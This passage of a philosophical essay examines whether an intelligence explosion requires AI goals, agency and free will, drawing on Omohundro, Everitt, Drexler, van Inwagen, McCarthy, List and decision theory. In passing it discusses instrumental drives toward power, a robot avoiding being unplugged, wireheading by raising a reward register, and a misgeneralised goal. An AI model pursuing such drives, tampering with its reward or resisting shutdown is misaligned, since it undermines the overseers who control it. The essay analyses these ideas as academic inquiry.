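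Gans's paperclip AI has the same problem with its successor that people have with AI. But this result assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing specialised AIs, and that the specialist will have a different goal. If the paperclip AI could give the specialist the same goal, or upgrade its own code instead, it would have less reason to avoid improving itself. The result also applies only to specialists in accumulating power, so the paperclip AI could still employ one that did research.

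### Would the goal survive self-improvement?

An explosion takes many rounds of self-improvement, so a motive that lasted for only one would not be enough. A machine that can rewrite its own code could also rewrite its goal, perhaps into one it had already achieved, and then have no further reason to improve.

Omohundro expected nearly all systems to protect their goals, because changing a goal is usually a bad way to achieve it. For example, an agent that loves books has good reason not to become one that burns them. In a 2016 paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and two colleagues found that whether this argument holds depends on how the agent evaluates its future.

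A chess machine that expects to win 100 more games could replace its goal with one that awards 1,000 points for doing nothing. It would then never play again. Everitt and his colleagues distinguish three ways of judging this change, which they call "hedonistic", "ignorant" and "realistic".

| How the machine judges the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
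| Hedonistic: by whatever goal it will have then | 100 | 1,000 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant: by its present goal, but without foreseeing that it will stop playing | 100 | 100 | No preference |
| Realistic: by its present goal, foreseeing that it will stop playing | 100 | 0 | Keeps its goal |

The ignorant machine might change its goal by accident if the change brought some small immediate benefit. Only the realistic machine is safe from this. Everitt and his colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent foresees the effects of a modification and judges them by its present goal.

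That conclusion is about whether an agent keeps its goal, and the goal itself may be a poor one. In his talk, Omohundro described a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to maximize the number in the register, it can stay faithful to that goal without ever playing chess, because increasing the number directly is easier. Changing the number would achieve nothing for a robot whose goal is to win actual games.

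Rational agents sometimes have reason to change their goals. Bostrom describes an agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its side of a bargain. It might make honouring its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. *AGI Safety Literature Review* makes the same point about contracts. An agent might also want to become more compassionate, or delete part of a complicated goal that takes up more memory than it is worth.

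Gallow finds that, in many simple cases, an agent with random desires is more likely than not to prefer keeping them. Suppose that an agent, Sia, can keep her desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose *a*. There are three possible outcomes: she keeps her desires and chooses *a*, keeps them and chooses *b*, or changes them and chooses *a*. Keeping her desires lets her choose the better of the first two, while changing them gives her only the third. If her present desire for each outcome comes from the same distribution, she prefers to keep her desires with probability 2/3.

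Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal on Monday does nothing to achieve it on Tuesday, but by then it no longer has the goal. This may be right about what counts as irrational, but to predict what a machine will do, we need to know how it chooses. The realistic machine in the table keeps its goal because its program compares future wins, whether or not rationality requires it to.

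### Where could the first goal come from?

Searle denied that a computer could have a goal at all. In "What Your Computer Can't Know", a 2014 review that covered Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he argued roughly as follows:

1. A real desire requires consciousness, or at least a system capable of it.
2. Running a program does not make a machine conscious, because computation exists only relative to an observer.
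3. So a computer has no real desires and only behaves as if it had them.
4. So we need not fear that superintelligent computers will set out to destroy us for reasons of their own.

The first two steps repeat Searle's long-standing views about minds. Only the last matters for an intelligence explosion, and it does not follow. Searle accepted in the review that behaviour is enough for many purposes, such as flying planes or winning at chess, but he thought malice has to be real. Yet when a chess program captures its opponent's queen, the queen is off the board whether or not the program wanted to capture it. Similarly, a program can select and carry out whichever plan it predicts will lead to a better successor without having any real desire to do so. Bostrom also allowed for systems so alien that they have nothing like human beliefs and desires.

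Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg accept that machines can have desires, but they deny that a narrow machine could expand its own. They set out their argument in a 2021 paper on why AlphaZero cannot become a general agent:

1. A machine can acquire new beliefs by itself, through learning.
2. It can acquire new desires only by deriving them from desires it already has, or through an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.
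3. To act in many different settings, it needs "productive" desires, which can guide behaviour across all of them.
4. It cannot derive productive desires from unproductive ones.
5. So a narrow machine cannot turn itself into a general agent by self-improvement.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which seems to conflict with Omohundro's account. His chess robot starts with a narrow desire and derives others for energy, money and computing power, which would guide it in almost any setting. The two cases differ in what "winning" means. For AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, winning is a property of positions on a simulated board, and nothing outside the board counts. Omohundro's robot wants to win games in the actual world, where somebody can unplug it. A narrow desire can still give a machine reasons to act in many settings if the machine understands how those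 settings affect what it wants. Jebari and Lundborg's argument is therefore strong when applied to AlphaZero, but much weaker when applied to a system that already knows a lot about the world and has one desire concerning it.

The second premise also allows for desires that a programmer causes without intending them. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys in a simple game and also came to collect keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that more capable systems would misunderstand their tasks so badly, but the example shows that a training program can give an agent a goal nobody chose. Training is outside the agent but can run on the same computer, so an outside influence in Jebari and Lundborg's sense is compatible with the isolation claim.

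An intelligence explosion might not require a general agent. A machine that wanted only to write better AI programs would have a narrow goal by most standards, but writing them is the only activity that has to continue from one round of self-improvement to the next.

The computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman object to machine agency in a different way. In "How Organisms Come to Know the World" (2022), they begin with *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that an agent finds in its surroundings. A brick can be part of a wall, a doorstop, a paperweight or a weapon. In outline, they argue that:

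1. General intelligence requires the ability to find and use new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance.
3. A program can work only with possibilities that somebody has defined in advance.
4. Organisms can go further because they maintain themselves, which gives them goals of their own and makes some things matter to them.
5. So no program will have general intelligence.

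A bacterium makes and repairs its own membrane, and it dies if it fails to. Sugar supplies the energy for this work, so it is good for the bacterium regardless of what anyone thinks. A language model does nothing to keep itself in existence. A company pays for its electricity and replaces its broken chips.

The third premise is the doubtful one. Nobody can list all the sentences of English in advance either, but a short program with a vocabulary and some rules of grammar can produce sentences that no one has ever written. Roli and his colleagues could answer that such a program only recombines old words, whereas a really new use may require a new concept. That is a reasonable worry about a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, but less of a worry for AI research, because every possible program, including every possible successor, is a string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. The possibilities are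 all defined in advance, and the difficulty is finding the good ones among so many.

If Roli and his colleagues are right, the program claim is false, but an intelligence explosion may still be possible. Chalmers's argument allows for AI systems that are not programs, so engineers might one day build machines that maintain themselves as organisms do.

### Improvement without a single agent

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described how rapid improvement could happen without any of these motives. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task. One might propose changes to a learning algorithm, another write the code, and another test it. Each finishes its task and stops. Services can also develop new services, so the collection can keep getting better at improving itself, although no part of it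 wants to. People can also use the collection to build agents, but the improvement does not depend on those agents.

Human organisations already work partly in this way. A typist at a car company may have no interest in better cars, but the letters she types help to produce them. An earlier paper, *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018), makes a related distinction between intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, and "techne", the ability to solve problems using tools and other technology. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, but techne has grown enormously. Jebari and Lundborg expected that if machines overtook human techne, the change would be prolonged rather than explosive, partly because techne varies so much from person to person.

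Present AI development is closer to Drexler's picture than to Omohundro's robot. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The system works under human direction. OpenAI says that "people still set our research priorities", and the company builds the next model because it wants to sell it.

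Under this arrangement, a machine doesn't need to develop its own goals, but the process may be slower. If a committee takes a week to choose the aim of each round, 100 rounds will take almost two years, however quickly the systems work. A company could avoid the delay by giving one instruction at the start, such as "keep improving your score on these tests". This is also compatible with the isolation claim, because the program can receive the instruction before isolation begins.

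The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that companies would replace limited tools with agents, because a system that decides for itself what to do next needs less supervision and can be more capable. Drexler thought that people could get the benefits of very powerful AI without giving up control to such agents. Whether they would choose to depends partly on competition. But if Drexler is right that services can do the work, the process of self-improvement does not require an agent that improves itself.

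### How much agency does an explosion require?

Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what an agent is. Daniel Dennett's definition is among the least demanding. To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to predict its behaviour by assuming that it has certain beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. For example, we can predict a chess computer's next move by asking what a player who wanted to win would do, without knowing anything about its circuits. Dennett holds that any system we can reliably and usefully predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires.

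Zachary Kenton, Tom Everitt and four colleagues proposed a stricter test in *Discovering Agents* (2022). They define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If somebody rewired a heater to cool the room, an ordinary thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and his colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

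This test works by intervention, so it suits programs well. To apply it to an AI system that designs its successors, one could change what makes a successor succeed, for example by rewarding small models instead of large ones, and give the system a chance to find out. The system passes if it begins to design small models, whereas a script that always makes the next model 10% larger fails. The strongest definition, biological autonomy, requires a system to produce and maintain itself, as Roli and his colleagues think an agent must.

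| System | Intentional stance | Causal test | Biological autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | No, unless we include its designers | No |
| Script that always enlarges the next model | Barely | No, unless we include its author | No |
| AI that changes its designs when the reward changes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes, if it or its evolution adapts | Yes |

An explosion run by people through services like Drexler's requires no individual AI to pass any of these tests. The people and services together would pass the causal test, because they would try something else when a method stopped working. If the people give one instruction and leave, something in the remaining process has to make those changes. A fixed script could make progress for a few rounds, but it could not respond when larger models stopped being better. The causal test is therefore a sensible minimum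 for an explosion that continues without people, though the whole process can pass it even if none of its parts does. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a modest example, since it would have kept different agents if they had been tested differently.

In Omohundro and Bostrom's version, a system with some unrelated goal decides to improve itself, which requires a stronger kind of agent. It must respond to changes in what works and predict how a change to its own code would affect its goal over a long period. None of these versions requires biological autonomy, unless Roli and his colleagues are right that only self-maintaining systems can be generally intelligent.

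"Goals of its own" can also mean goals that nobody else gave the system. In this sense, an AI that pursued its makers' instruction through a thousand successors would have no goal of its own. It could still meet every condition for an intelligence explosion, because an instruction affects a program's behavior in the same way whoever wrote it.

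## Must a self-improving system have free will?

A program instructed to build a better successor may seem to have no choice. If its code and inputs determine everything it does, then in one sense it could not have built a different successor, or none at all. This complicates the standard argument for an intelligence explosion, which is about what systems *can* do. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can act differently if the past determines what they do.

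### What "can" means

Chalmers assumes a link between capacity, motivation and action that resembles the conditional analysis of ability, which David Hume and many later compatibilists favoured. In one common version, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. On this analysis, a woman who ordered tea could have ordered coffee, even in a deterministic world, because she would have done so if she had tried.

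The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) quotes Keith Lehrer's well-known 1968 counterexample to the conditional analysis. Somebody offers a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls to a man who has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, so the conditional analysis implies that he can. This is wrong, because he cannot bring himself to choose one and so is unable to touch them.

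An AI system could be in the same position. Suppose a company trains a model to be very good at designing AI systems, but also trains it so thoroughly against building successors that no request or reward could make it try. The conditional analysis implies that the model can build a successor, because it would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it can't.

Lehrer's example does not refute Chalmers, whose argument needs only one half of the analysis, namely that a system with the capacity would use it if motivated. Lehrer attacked the other half, that any system which would succeed if motivated has the capacity. Chalmers can say either that the averse model lacks the capacity or that it has the capacity and a motivational defeater. The choice affects what "absent defeaters" means. Outside engineers might remove the aversion by retraining the model, but in an isolated system nobody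 could, and the model's skill would then contribute nothing to an explosion.

Donald Davidson tried to repair the analysis by replacing trying with having beliefs and desires that would make the action reasonable, but Lehrer's man cannot have the desire. Christopher Peacocke added that the possibility of trying must be "close", meaning that we can't safely rule it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if the aversion is a passing mood, the man could easily have been in a different one, yet he still can't touch the candy now. This is a problem for a definition of ability, but it hardly affects a forecast, because a passing aversion in a self-improving system would only delay an explosion, while a permanent one could prevent it.

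The half that Chalmers does need has a different counterexample. A good golfer misses an easy putt in perfect weather, despite having the ability, the motivation and the right circumstances to make it. One reply is that she had a general ability to make such putts but lacked the specific ability to make that one. For an explosion, probabilities are simpler to use. If each AI system has a 90% chance of building a better one and gets one attempt, the chance of 49 successes in a row is about 0.6%. With three independent attempts each, it is about 95%. A reliable explosion therefore depends less on the exact meaning of "can" than on whether systems get more than one attempt.

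### Is anything up to a deterministic program?

Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument is the best-known argument for incompatibilism. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes his short version: if determinism is true, everything we do follows from the laws of nature and what happened long ago. Neither is up to us, so what we do is not up to us either.

The Information Philosopher, a website on free will, sets out the formal version from van Inwagen's 1983 book *An Essay on Free Will*. Let N(p) mean that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, a choice about whether p. The argument uses two rules:

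- *Alpha*: if p is necessarily true, then N(p).
- *Beta*: if N(p), and N(if p then q), then N(q).

Let H be the complete state of the world at some time long ago, L the laws of nature, and P any truth about what happens now. The argument then goes:

1. Determinism implies that, necessarily, if H and L are true, then P is true.
2. So, necessarily, if H is true, then (if L then P).
3. By Alpha, N(if H, then (if L then P)).
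4. Nobody has a choice about the remote past, so N(H).
5. By Beta, N(if L then P).
6. Nobody has a choice about the laws, so N(L).
7. By Beta, N(P).

Uzquiano's *The Consequence Argument* explains that the argument depends mainly on Beta, which transfers our powerlessness over the past and the laws to our present acts. Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to Beta. Suppose that I could toss a fair coin but don't. The coin does not land heads, and I have no choice about that, because I can't make a fair coin land heads. For the same reason, I have no choice about its not landing tails. Alpha and Beta together imply that I have no choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But I do, since I could have tossed it.

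Van Inwagen then revised the argument, and *How to Make Beta Better* (2025) contends that the new version, unlike the original, is valid. Bajić, in a study of the dispute over such counterexamples, concludes that strict conditions on what counts as one make constructive debate much harder. A compatibilist can also accept that the argument is valid but reject a premise. David Lewis argued in 1981 that a person in a deterministic world could have acted otherwise, in the sense that she was able to do something and, if she had done it, a law of nature would already have been broken. She would not need the ability to break a law herself.

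An intelligence explosion does not depend on which side of this argument is right. Suppose a program finishes building a better successor at noon. If van Inwagen is right and determinism is true, nobody has a choice about this, including the program. The successor is still ready at noon, and it can be better than the program that built it whether or not that program was free.

Indeterminism would not obviously help the program either. AI developers often use random numbers in training, and they usually get them from a deterministic formula that produces numbers with no obvious pattern. They could use a device that measures radioactive decay instead. The consequence argument would then not apply to the training, because it would no longer be deterministic, but there is no reason to expect it to produce better models.

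An incompatibilist could claim that only a free agent can have a new idea, and that progress will stop when a program has used up the ideas in its training data. This would be a serious objection to the program claim, but it depends on a prediction about what programs will fail to design. The consequence argument does not support that prediction. It implies that if determinism is true, everyone who has ever had a new idea had no choice about having it.

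### McCarthy's free will for robots

The computer scientist John McCarthy (2000) treated free will as something engineers would have to design. His motto was "I can, but I won't", which he thought even fairly simple computer systems could represent and act on. He was a compatibilist, and was mainly interested in the choices that make a robot useful. He observed that East Germany had denied its citizens choices, not the kind of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

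McCarthy defines what part of a system can do by disconnecting that part's outputs and letting an outsider supply them instead. The part can bring about a result if some series of outputs would produce it. His example is a deterministic machine with three parts, all starting in state 0. At the first step, part 1 sends the number 2 to part 2, which adds it to its own state. Part 2 therefore goes from 0 to 2, and since its state never falls, it will never be in state 1. But if part 1 had sent a 1, part 2 would have gone to state 1. So part 1 can put part 2 into state 1, but won't. Part 3 can't, because nothing it sends would cancel the 2.

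McCarthy's definition of "can" gives a deterministic machine abilities that it never uses, as Chalmers's argument requires. But the definition is so generous that if superintelligence can run on a computer at all, any program that prints text "can" write the code for it, because that code is some series of characters. The program's skill makes no difference, because McCarthy's "can" depends on the program's position in the world and not on what is inside it.

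McCarthy was aware of this problem. If we disconnect a person at the joints, he writes, the person can jump over a building, since some series of joint movements would achieve it. If we disconnect the person at the nerves that control the muscles, he can no longer do that, but he can still ride a unicycle without having learned how. If we disconnect him at an imagined organ of will that only issues decisions, he cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because he does not know it. McCarthy thought each of these meanings of "can" was useful for some purpose. Chalmers needs a meaning close to the last, in which a system can design a successor only if it would know how to carry out the decision to do so.

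In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2002) describes a simple kind of free will, which a machine has if one part of it works out the available actions and their consequences, and another part then picks the action whose consequences it prefers. Greedy John, for example, can choose between an action that would leave him with $2 million and one that would leave him with $1 million. He can use his theory of the world to work out what each action would lead to, but not which he will take. That depends on his preference for wealth.

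On McCarthy's account, a chess program has a little free will because it compares moves. A program that looks up every position in a table has none, even if it always makes the same moves as the first. Deciding whether to walk through a thorny bush involves free will, but blinking when something flies at your eye doesn't. McCarthy also thought that much training and practice is meant to replace choice with automatic reactions.

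An intelligence explosion does not strictly require this kind of free will, because a lookup table with the right entries would build the same successors. But nobody could fill in the table without already knowing how to design the successors. McCarthy suggested that a program as good at chess as Deep Blue, but using a millionth of the computation, would very likely need a more elaborate way of representing its choices. If so, free will in his sense saves computation, which is useful for a program running on fixed hardware.

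### List's three conditions

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets a somewhat higher standard. He thinks a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

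To decide whether a system meets the conditions for free will, List asks whether we have to see it as meeting them to explain its behaviour. We can describe a simple chess computer as choosing the best move, but describing it as a device that turns each position into another by a fixed rule explains its behaviour just as well. List therefore denies that the computer has free will, whereas McCarthy credited it with a little.

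The condition about alternatives seems to exclude any deterministic program. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose we know an AI system's goals and the information it has, but not the charge on every transistor. Some arrangements of charges consistent with what we know would lead the system to build design A, and others would lead it to build design B. At the level of goals and information, both designs are possible, even though the exact charges allow only one.

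An incompatibilist will reply that if nobody has a choice about the charges, and the charges fix the design, then nobody has a choice about the design, at whatever level we describe it. List can answer that "could have done otherwise" was always about the level at which agents make choices. Both sides expect the same design to appear, so their disagreement doesn't affect whether an explosion happens.

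List's test also seems to depend on who is doing the explaining. McCarthy imagined superhuman Martians who could work out a chess program's next move from its electronics. If they could do the same for us, they wouldn't need to see us as agents, and by List's test we might lose our free will when they arrived. List could reply that the Martians would miss the fact that we would have done the same thing if slightly different neurons had fired. That is plausible, but the test then becomes whether a system has patterns at the level of goals, and even a simple chess computer has some.

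List discusses two doubts about language models. The first is that a model may give different people inconsistent answers, as if it had no stable beliefs and only strung likely words together. He regards this as largely an empirical question, since accurate beliefs might help a model predict text. The second is that most AI systems do nothing until somebody prompts them. He compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is suspended for part of the year.

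Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applied conditions like List's to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and a way of carrying out plans. According to Mindplex's *AI agents show signs of free will*, he examined Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional drone with the abilities of modern unmanned aircraft. He concluded that both meet all three conditions, and told The Debrief that to understand and predict the latest agents, we need to assume they have free will.

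The drone is weak evidence, because its inventor decides what it can do. Voyager is more interesting, since it sets itself tasks, writes small programs to carry them out, and saves the ones that work so it can reuse them. This modestly improves its abilities, although the language model inside it never changes. But we may not need to ascribe free will to Voyager to predict what it will do. A programmer might predict it just as well by reading its prompts and stored programs.

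In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Maud van Lier questions whether large language models are agents. She wants to reserve the word "agent" for systems that things can be "up to", in van Inwagen's phrase. If a person writes the prompt, a company chooses the training data and a program selects each word by a fixed rule, it is hard to say what is up to the model.

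An AI system that designed successors for years without human help would probably have free will in List's sense, because engineers could predict its next project far more easily from its goals than from its transistors. But this is not an additional requirement for an intelligence explosion. The system would have to respond to what worked and keep trying alternatives anyway, and "free will" in List's sense is a name for such behaviour.

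### Reasoning about options that a program won't take

In *Decision theory presupposes free will* (2024), List argues that the usual theory of rational choice makes sense only if decision-makers can choose between alternatives. Whether or not he is right about people, anyone who writes a decision-making program faces a practical version of the problem. To choose the better of two successors, a program has to work out what would happen if it built each one, but it will build only one. If the program is deterministic, building the other is inconsistent with its own code, and it may be able to prove this.

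*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) introduces the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and affects it only through the controller, so he can ask what each button would do and press the best one. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. Her action is itself a fact about that world, and she takes only one. Most theories of rational choice are about agents like Alexei, but a program that redesigns itself is like Emmy.

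Their main example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and how the world works, and it follows this rule:

- Look for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y".
- If you find a proof in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
- If you find no such proof in the time allowed, take the $10.

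This looks safe, because the $10 bill is worth more and the agent takes it by default. Yet if the agent searches for long enough, it will always take the $5. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The reasoning goes:

1. Suppose that there is a proof of S.
2. The agent will find the proof and take the $5.
3. It will then get $5, so the first half of S is true.
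4. It will not take the $10. In standard logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of S is true too.
5. So if S is provable, S is true.
6. The agent can go through these steps itself, so it can prove that if S is provable, then S is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable.
8. So the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

S is true because the agent does not take the $10, so the agent has not made a logical error. The mistake is in the design, which uses the "if" of standard logic where it needs a counterfactual. We want to know what the agent *would* get if it took the $10, which is $10.

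The problem remains if the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. The probability of getting $10, given that the agent takes the $10 bill, is the probability that both happen divided by the probability that the agent takes the bill. If the agent is certain that it won't take the bill, this is 0/0, which is undefined.

The same problem could arise if the agent were choosing between successors instead of bills. If one successor would bring a 5% improvement and the other 10%, an agent whose spurious proofs always led it to choose the worse one would need 95 rounds for a hundredfold gain instead of 49. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* notes that such proofs can lead an agent that acts on them to take any action, whether it finds the proof itself or an adversary supplies it. The agent might therefore never build a successor, even though it had the ability and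 the motive to do so.

### Proposed repairs

One proposal is to have the agent look for short proofs first and act on whatever it proves about both bills. This works in the simple version of the problem, where it is easy to prove that taking a bill gets you that bill. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too, and that they hardly get longer when the world is harder to predict. In a complicated world, the agent may therefore reach the spurious proof first. Choosing between AI designs is one such case, because a genuine proof of what a design will do would be extremely long, if one exists.

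Another proposal relies on the agent's uncertainty about what it will do. Even if it knows its code perfectly, it cannot be sure that its hardware will work. Every action therefore has some probability, and the agent can calculate the expected result of each without dividing by zero. The answers may still be absurd. Suppose the agent almost always takes the left path and would take the right path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may then predict that going right would be a disaster, because it imagines going right only with a broken computer. If it keeps left only for this reason, it has chosen without considering where the right path leads.

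A third repair is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes an action it would not otherwise choose and learns from the result. In one version, if the agent becomes too sure which action it will take, it takes a different one. The agent can then learn from experience that a $10 bill is worth $10.

But doing something as an unpredictable exception can have different results from doing it as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, interviewed by an excellent judge of character. A one-off theft that nobody could have predicted might go unpunished and so look profitable, but the interviewer would not hire anyone who stole as a policy. Exploration is also riskier when the agent is choosing a successor. An agent that explores in 1% of its choices has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 49 rounds, and one bad successor might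 end the series.

*Achilles Heels* describes a repair for agents that use proofs. If the agent finds a proof that it will take a certain action, it takes a different one. No proof of what the agent will do can then follow from its axioms if they are consistent, because the agent would make the proven statement false. So the agent can't come to know that it will not take the $10, and this ignorance protects it from bad reasoning about its alternatives.

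None of these repairs is a general theory of what would happen if a program did something its code rules out. Demski and Garrabrant call this the problem of logical counterfactuals and regard it as open. They suspect that human decision-making involves something we do not yet understand, since people easily take the $10. They mean the example to show a confusion about choice that remains even when an agent knows everything relevant about the world. They are not predicting that intelligent machines will get stuck in this way.

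### Newcomb's problem and the choice of a successor

Demski and Garrabrant also discuss worlds in which something can predict the agent. The classic case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take it alone, or left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

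| Choice | If the prediction is right (99%) | If the prediction is wrong (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

The figures in the last column assume that your choice is evidence about what is in the closed box. An evidential decision theorist uses these figures and takes only the closed box. A causal decision theorist considers only what each choice would cause. Your choice now can't change what is already in the closed box. Whatever it contains, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more, so she takes both.

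Predictors this good are hypothetical for people, but anyone with a copy of a program's code and the same inputs can predict what it will do by running it. A system that works alongside thousands of copies of itself encounters such predictors all the time.

Suppose that an AI uses causal decision theory and can rewrite itself on Monday. On Friday it will face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor will base her prediction on a scan of its code. If she scans the code on Wednesday, a rewrite on Monday can affect what she finds. Rewriting itself to take one box will cause her to predict that it will do so and put in the $1 million. The AI expects $990,000 with the rewrite and $11,000 without it, so it rewrites itself.

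If the predictor scanned the code on Sunday, the box's contents are already fixed when the AI rewrites itself on Monday. The rewrite can't put $1 million in the box, and a successor that took one box would only give up $1,000. So the AI builds a successor with a peculiar rule: take both boxes if the scan came before Monday's rewrite, and one box if it came after. An evidential decision theorist would build a successor that takes one box either way, because building one is good evidence that Sunday's scan predicted this.

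So two AI systems with the same goal, information and skill would build different successors, because they were programmed with different theories of what it means for an action to bring about a result. This limits the neutrality claim in one respect, since a designer who gives an agent an explicit decision theory has to choose one. But someone explaining what the agent does needs to know only which theory is in its code, not which is correct.

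Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017 partly to avoid the peculiar rule. An agent that follows the theory treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. The predictor computed the same function when she examined the agent's code, so the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of both her computation and its own. It takes one box whether the scan was on Sunday or Wednesday, and Newcomb's problem gives it no reason to rewrite itself.

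Updateless decision theory is closely related. In it, an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed it to do. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then estimates the probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she gets a high one. She then loses 50 cents on average, compared with 25 cents if she never shows a card. Before the deal, she would therefore want to commit to never showing her card, and an updateless agent would hide even a low one.

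The theory assumes that the earlier self can foresee every situation. This is a serious limitation for self-improvement, because a more intelligent successor should think of possibilities that its maker never considered.

William MacAskill criticised functional decision theory in 2019 using a case in which you must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill you if you take it, and the right box is safe but costs $100. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one, and she told you so in a note. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box, because agents who do so almost never find a bomb there. But you know the bomb is there. Defenders reply that a policy of taking the left box saves $100 in nearly every case. Although this is a good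 reason to build an agent with that policy, it is a poor reason to take the left box once you know it contains the bomb.

MacAskill also objected that there may be no fact about which function a physical process computes, which is similar to Searle's earlier objection about programs. Another critic, Wolfgang Schwarz, described a man deciding whether to have children who knows that having them would make him miserable. If his father faced the same choice and also followed functional decision theory, the theory may imply that the son should have children, because he might otherwise never have existed.

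The theory also needs an account of what would be true if a function's output were different. Yudkowsky and Soares did not claim to have a complete one, so their agent can face the five-and-ten problem again.

### Can a program know what it will decide?

Many of these difficulties arise because an agent knows too much about its own decision, but there are limits to how much it can know. No general method can guarantee that a program will predict its own decisions correctly, because a programmer could add an instruction to look at the prediction and do the opposite. The proof about the halting problem uses a similar argument.

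A program could avoid this by never looking at the prediction, but computing the prediction would still take time. In his 1971 note, Good connected free will with the speed of computation. For example, if a decision takes an hour to compute, a program that first runs a copy of itself to find out what it will decide needs two hours on the same chips, so it might as well just decide. An outsider with chips twice as fast could know the decision in half an hour.

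In a 2012 paper, "A Turing Test for Free Will", the physicist Seth Lloyd argued that quantum mechanics adds only randomness to our decisions, and that computation better explains why we feel free. Even a deterministic decision can be unpredictable to the one who makes it. This remains true when deciders have a time limit, because any general method of predicting their decisions must sometimes take longer than they do. Lloyd's test identifies systems that are likely to believe they have free will, and he thought a machine could pass it.

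These results rule out only a method that works in every case. A program can easily predict many of its own decisions from its preferences. List similarly notes that friends who know his preferences can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink in a bar. Not knowing its decision does not fully protect a program from the five-and-ten problem. Demski and Garrabrant say that realistic agents, which do not know every logical consequence of what they know, may still run into it.

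A deterministic program can reasonably treat its options as open because it has not yet computed what it will do. McCarthy made this point about programs that decide by reasoning, arguing that such a program can appropriately consider anything that some series of its outputs could achieve.

This may not hold if a faster outsider tells the program what she predicts it will do. If the program would fulfill any of several predictions after hearing it, she can control the program by choosing which one to announce. If it always does the opposite of what she announces, she can't announce a correct prediction. A program that expects to meet such predictors would benefit from deciding in advance how to respond to their predictions.

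### Improvement by trial and testing

A system such as the Darwin Gödel Machine avoids most of these puzzles because it builds its candidates before choosing between them. It can build an agent with a new editing tool and test it, so it does not need a theory to predict the result. The part that selects agents reacts to scores without working out the consequences of alternative choices, so it does not need free will in McCarthy's sense.

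A program can improve itself even if no single change comes from an ability to make improvements. Anthony Kenny gave the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime, which doesn't show that he is able to hit it. But if one random change in 50 improves a program, a batch of 100 independent changes has an 87% chance of including at least one improvement, and testing can find it. In another of Kenny's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, he can pick a card on request that is either red or black, but he cannot pick a red one on request. Similarly, a search may reliably find some improvement without being able to produce any particular one.

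Trial and error becomes impractical when each trial takes a lot of time and computing power. If training a successor takes three months and all of a company's chips, trying 20 candidates takes five years. A person or program then has to predict which candidates are worth building, which means considering designs that will never exist. Human researchers already do this without a theory of logical counterfactuals, and a program trained on their work might learn to do it equally well. It would then have free will in McCarthy's sense, without needing to reason from proofs about its own code.

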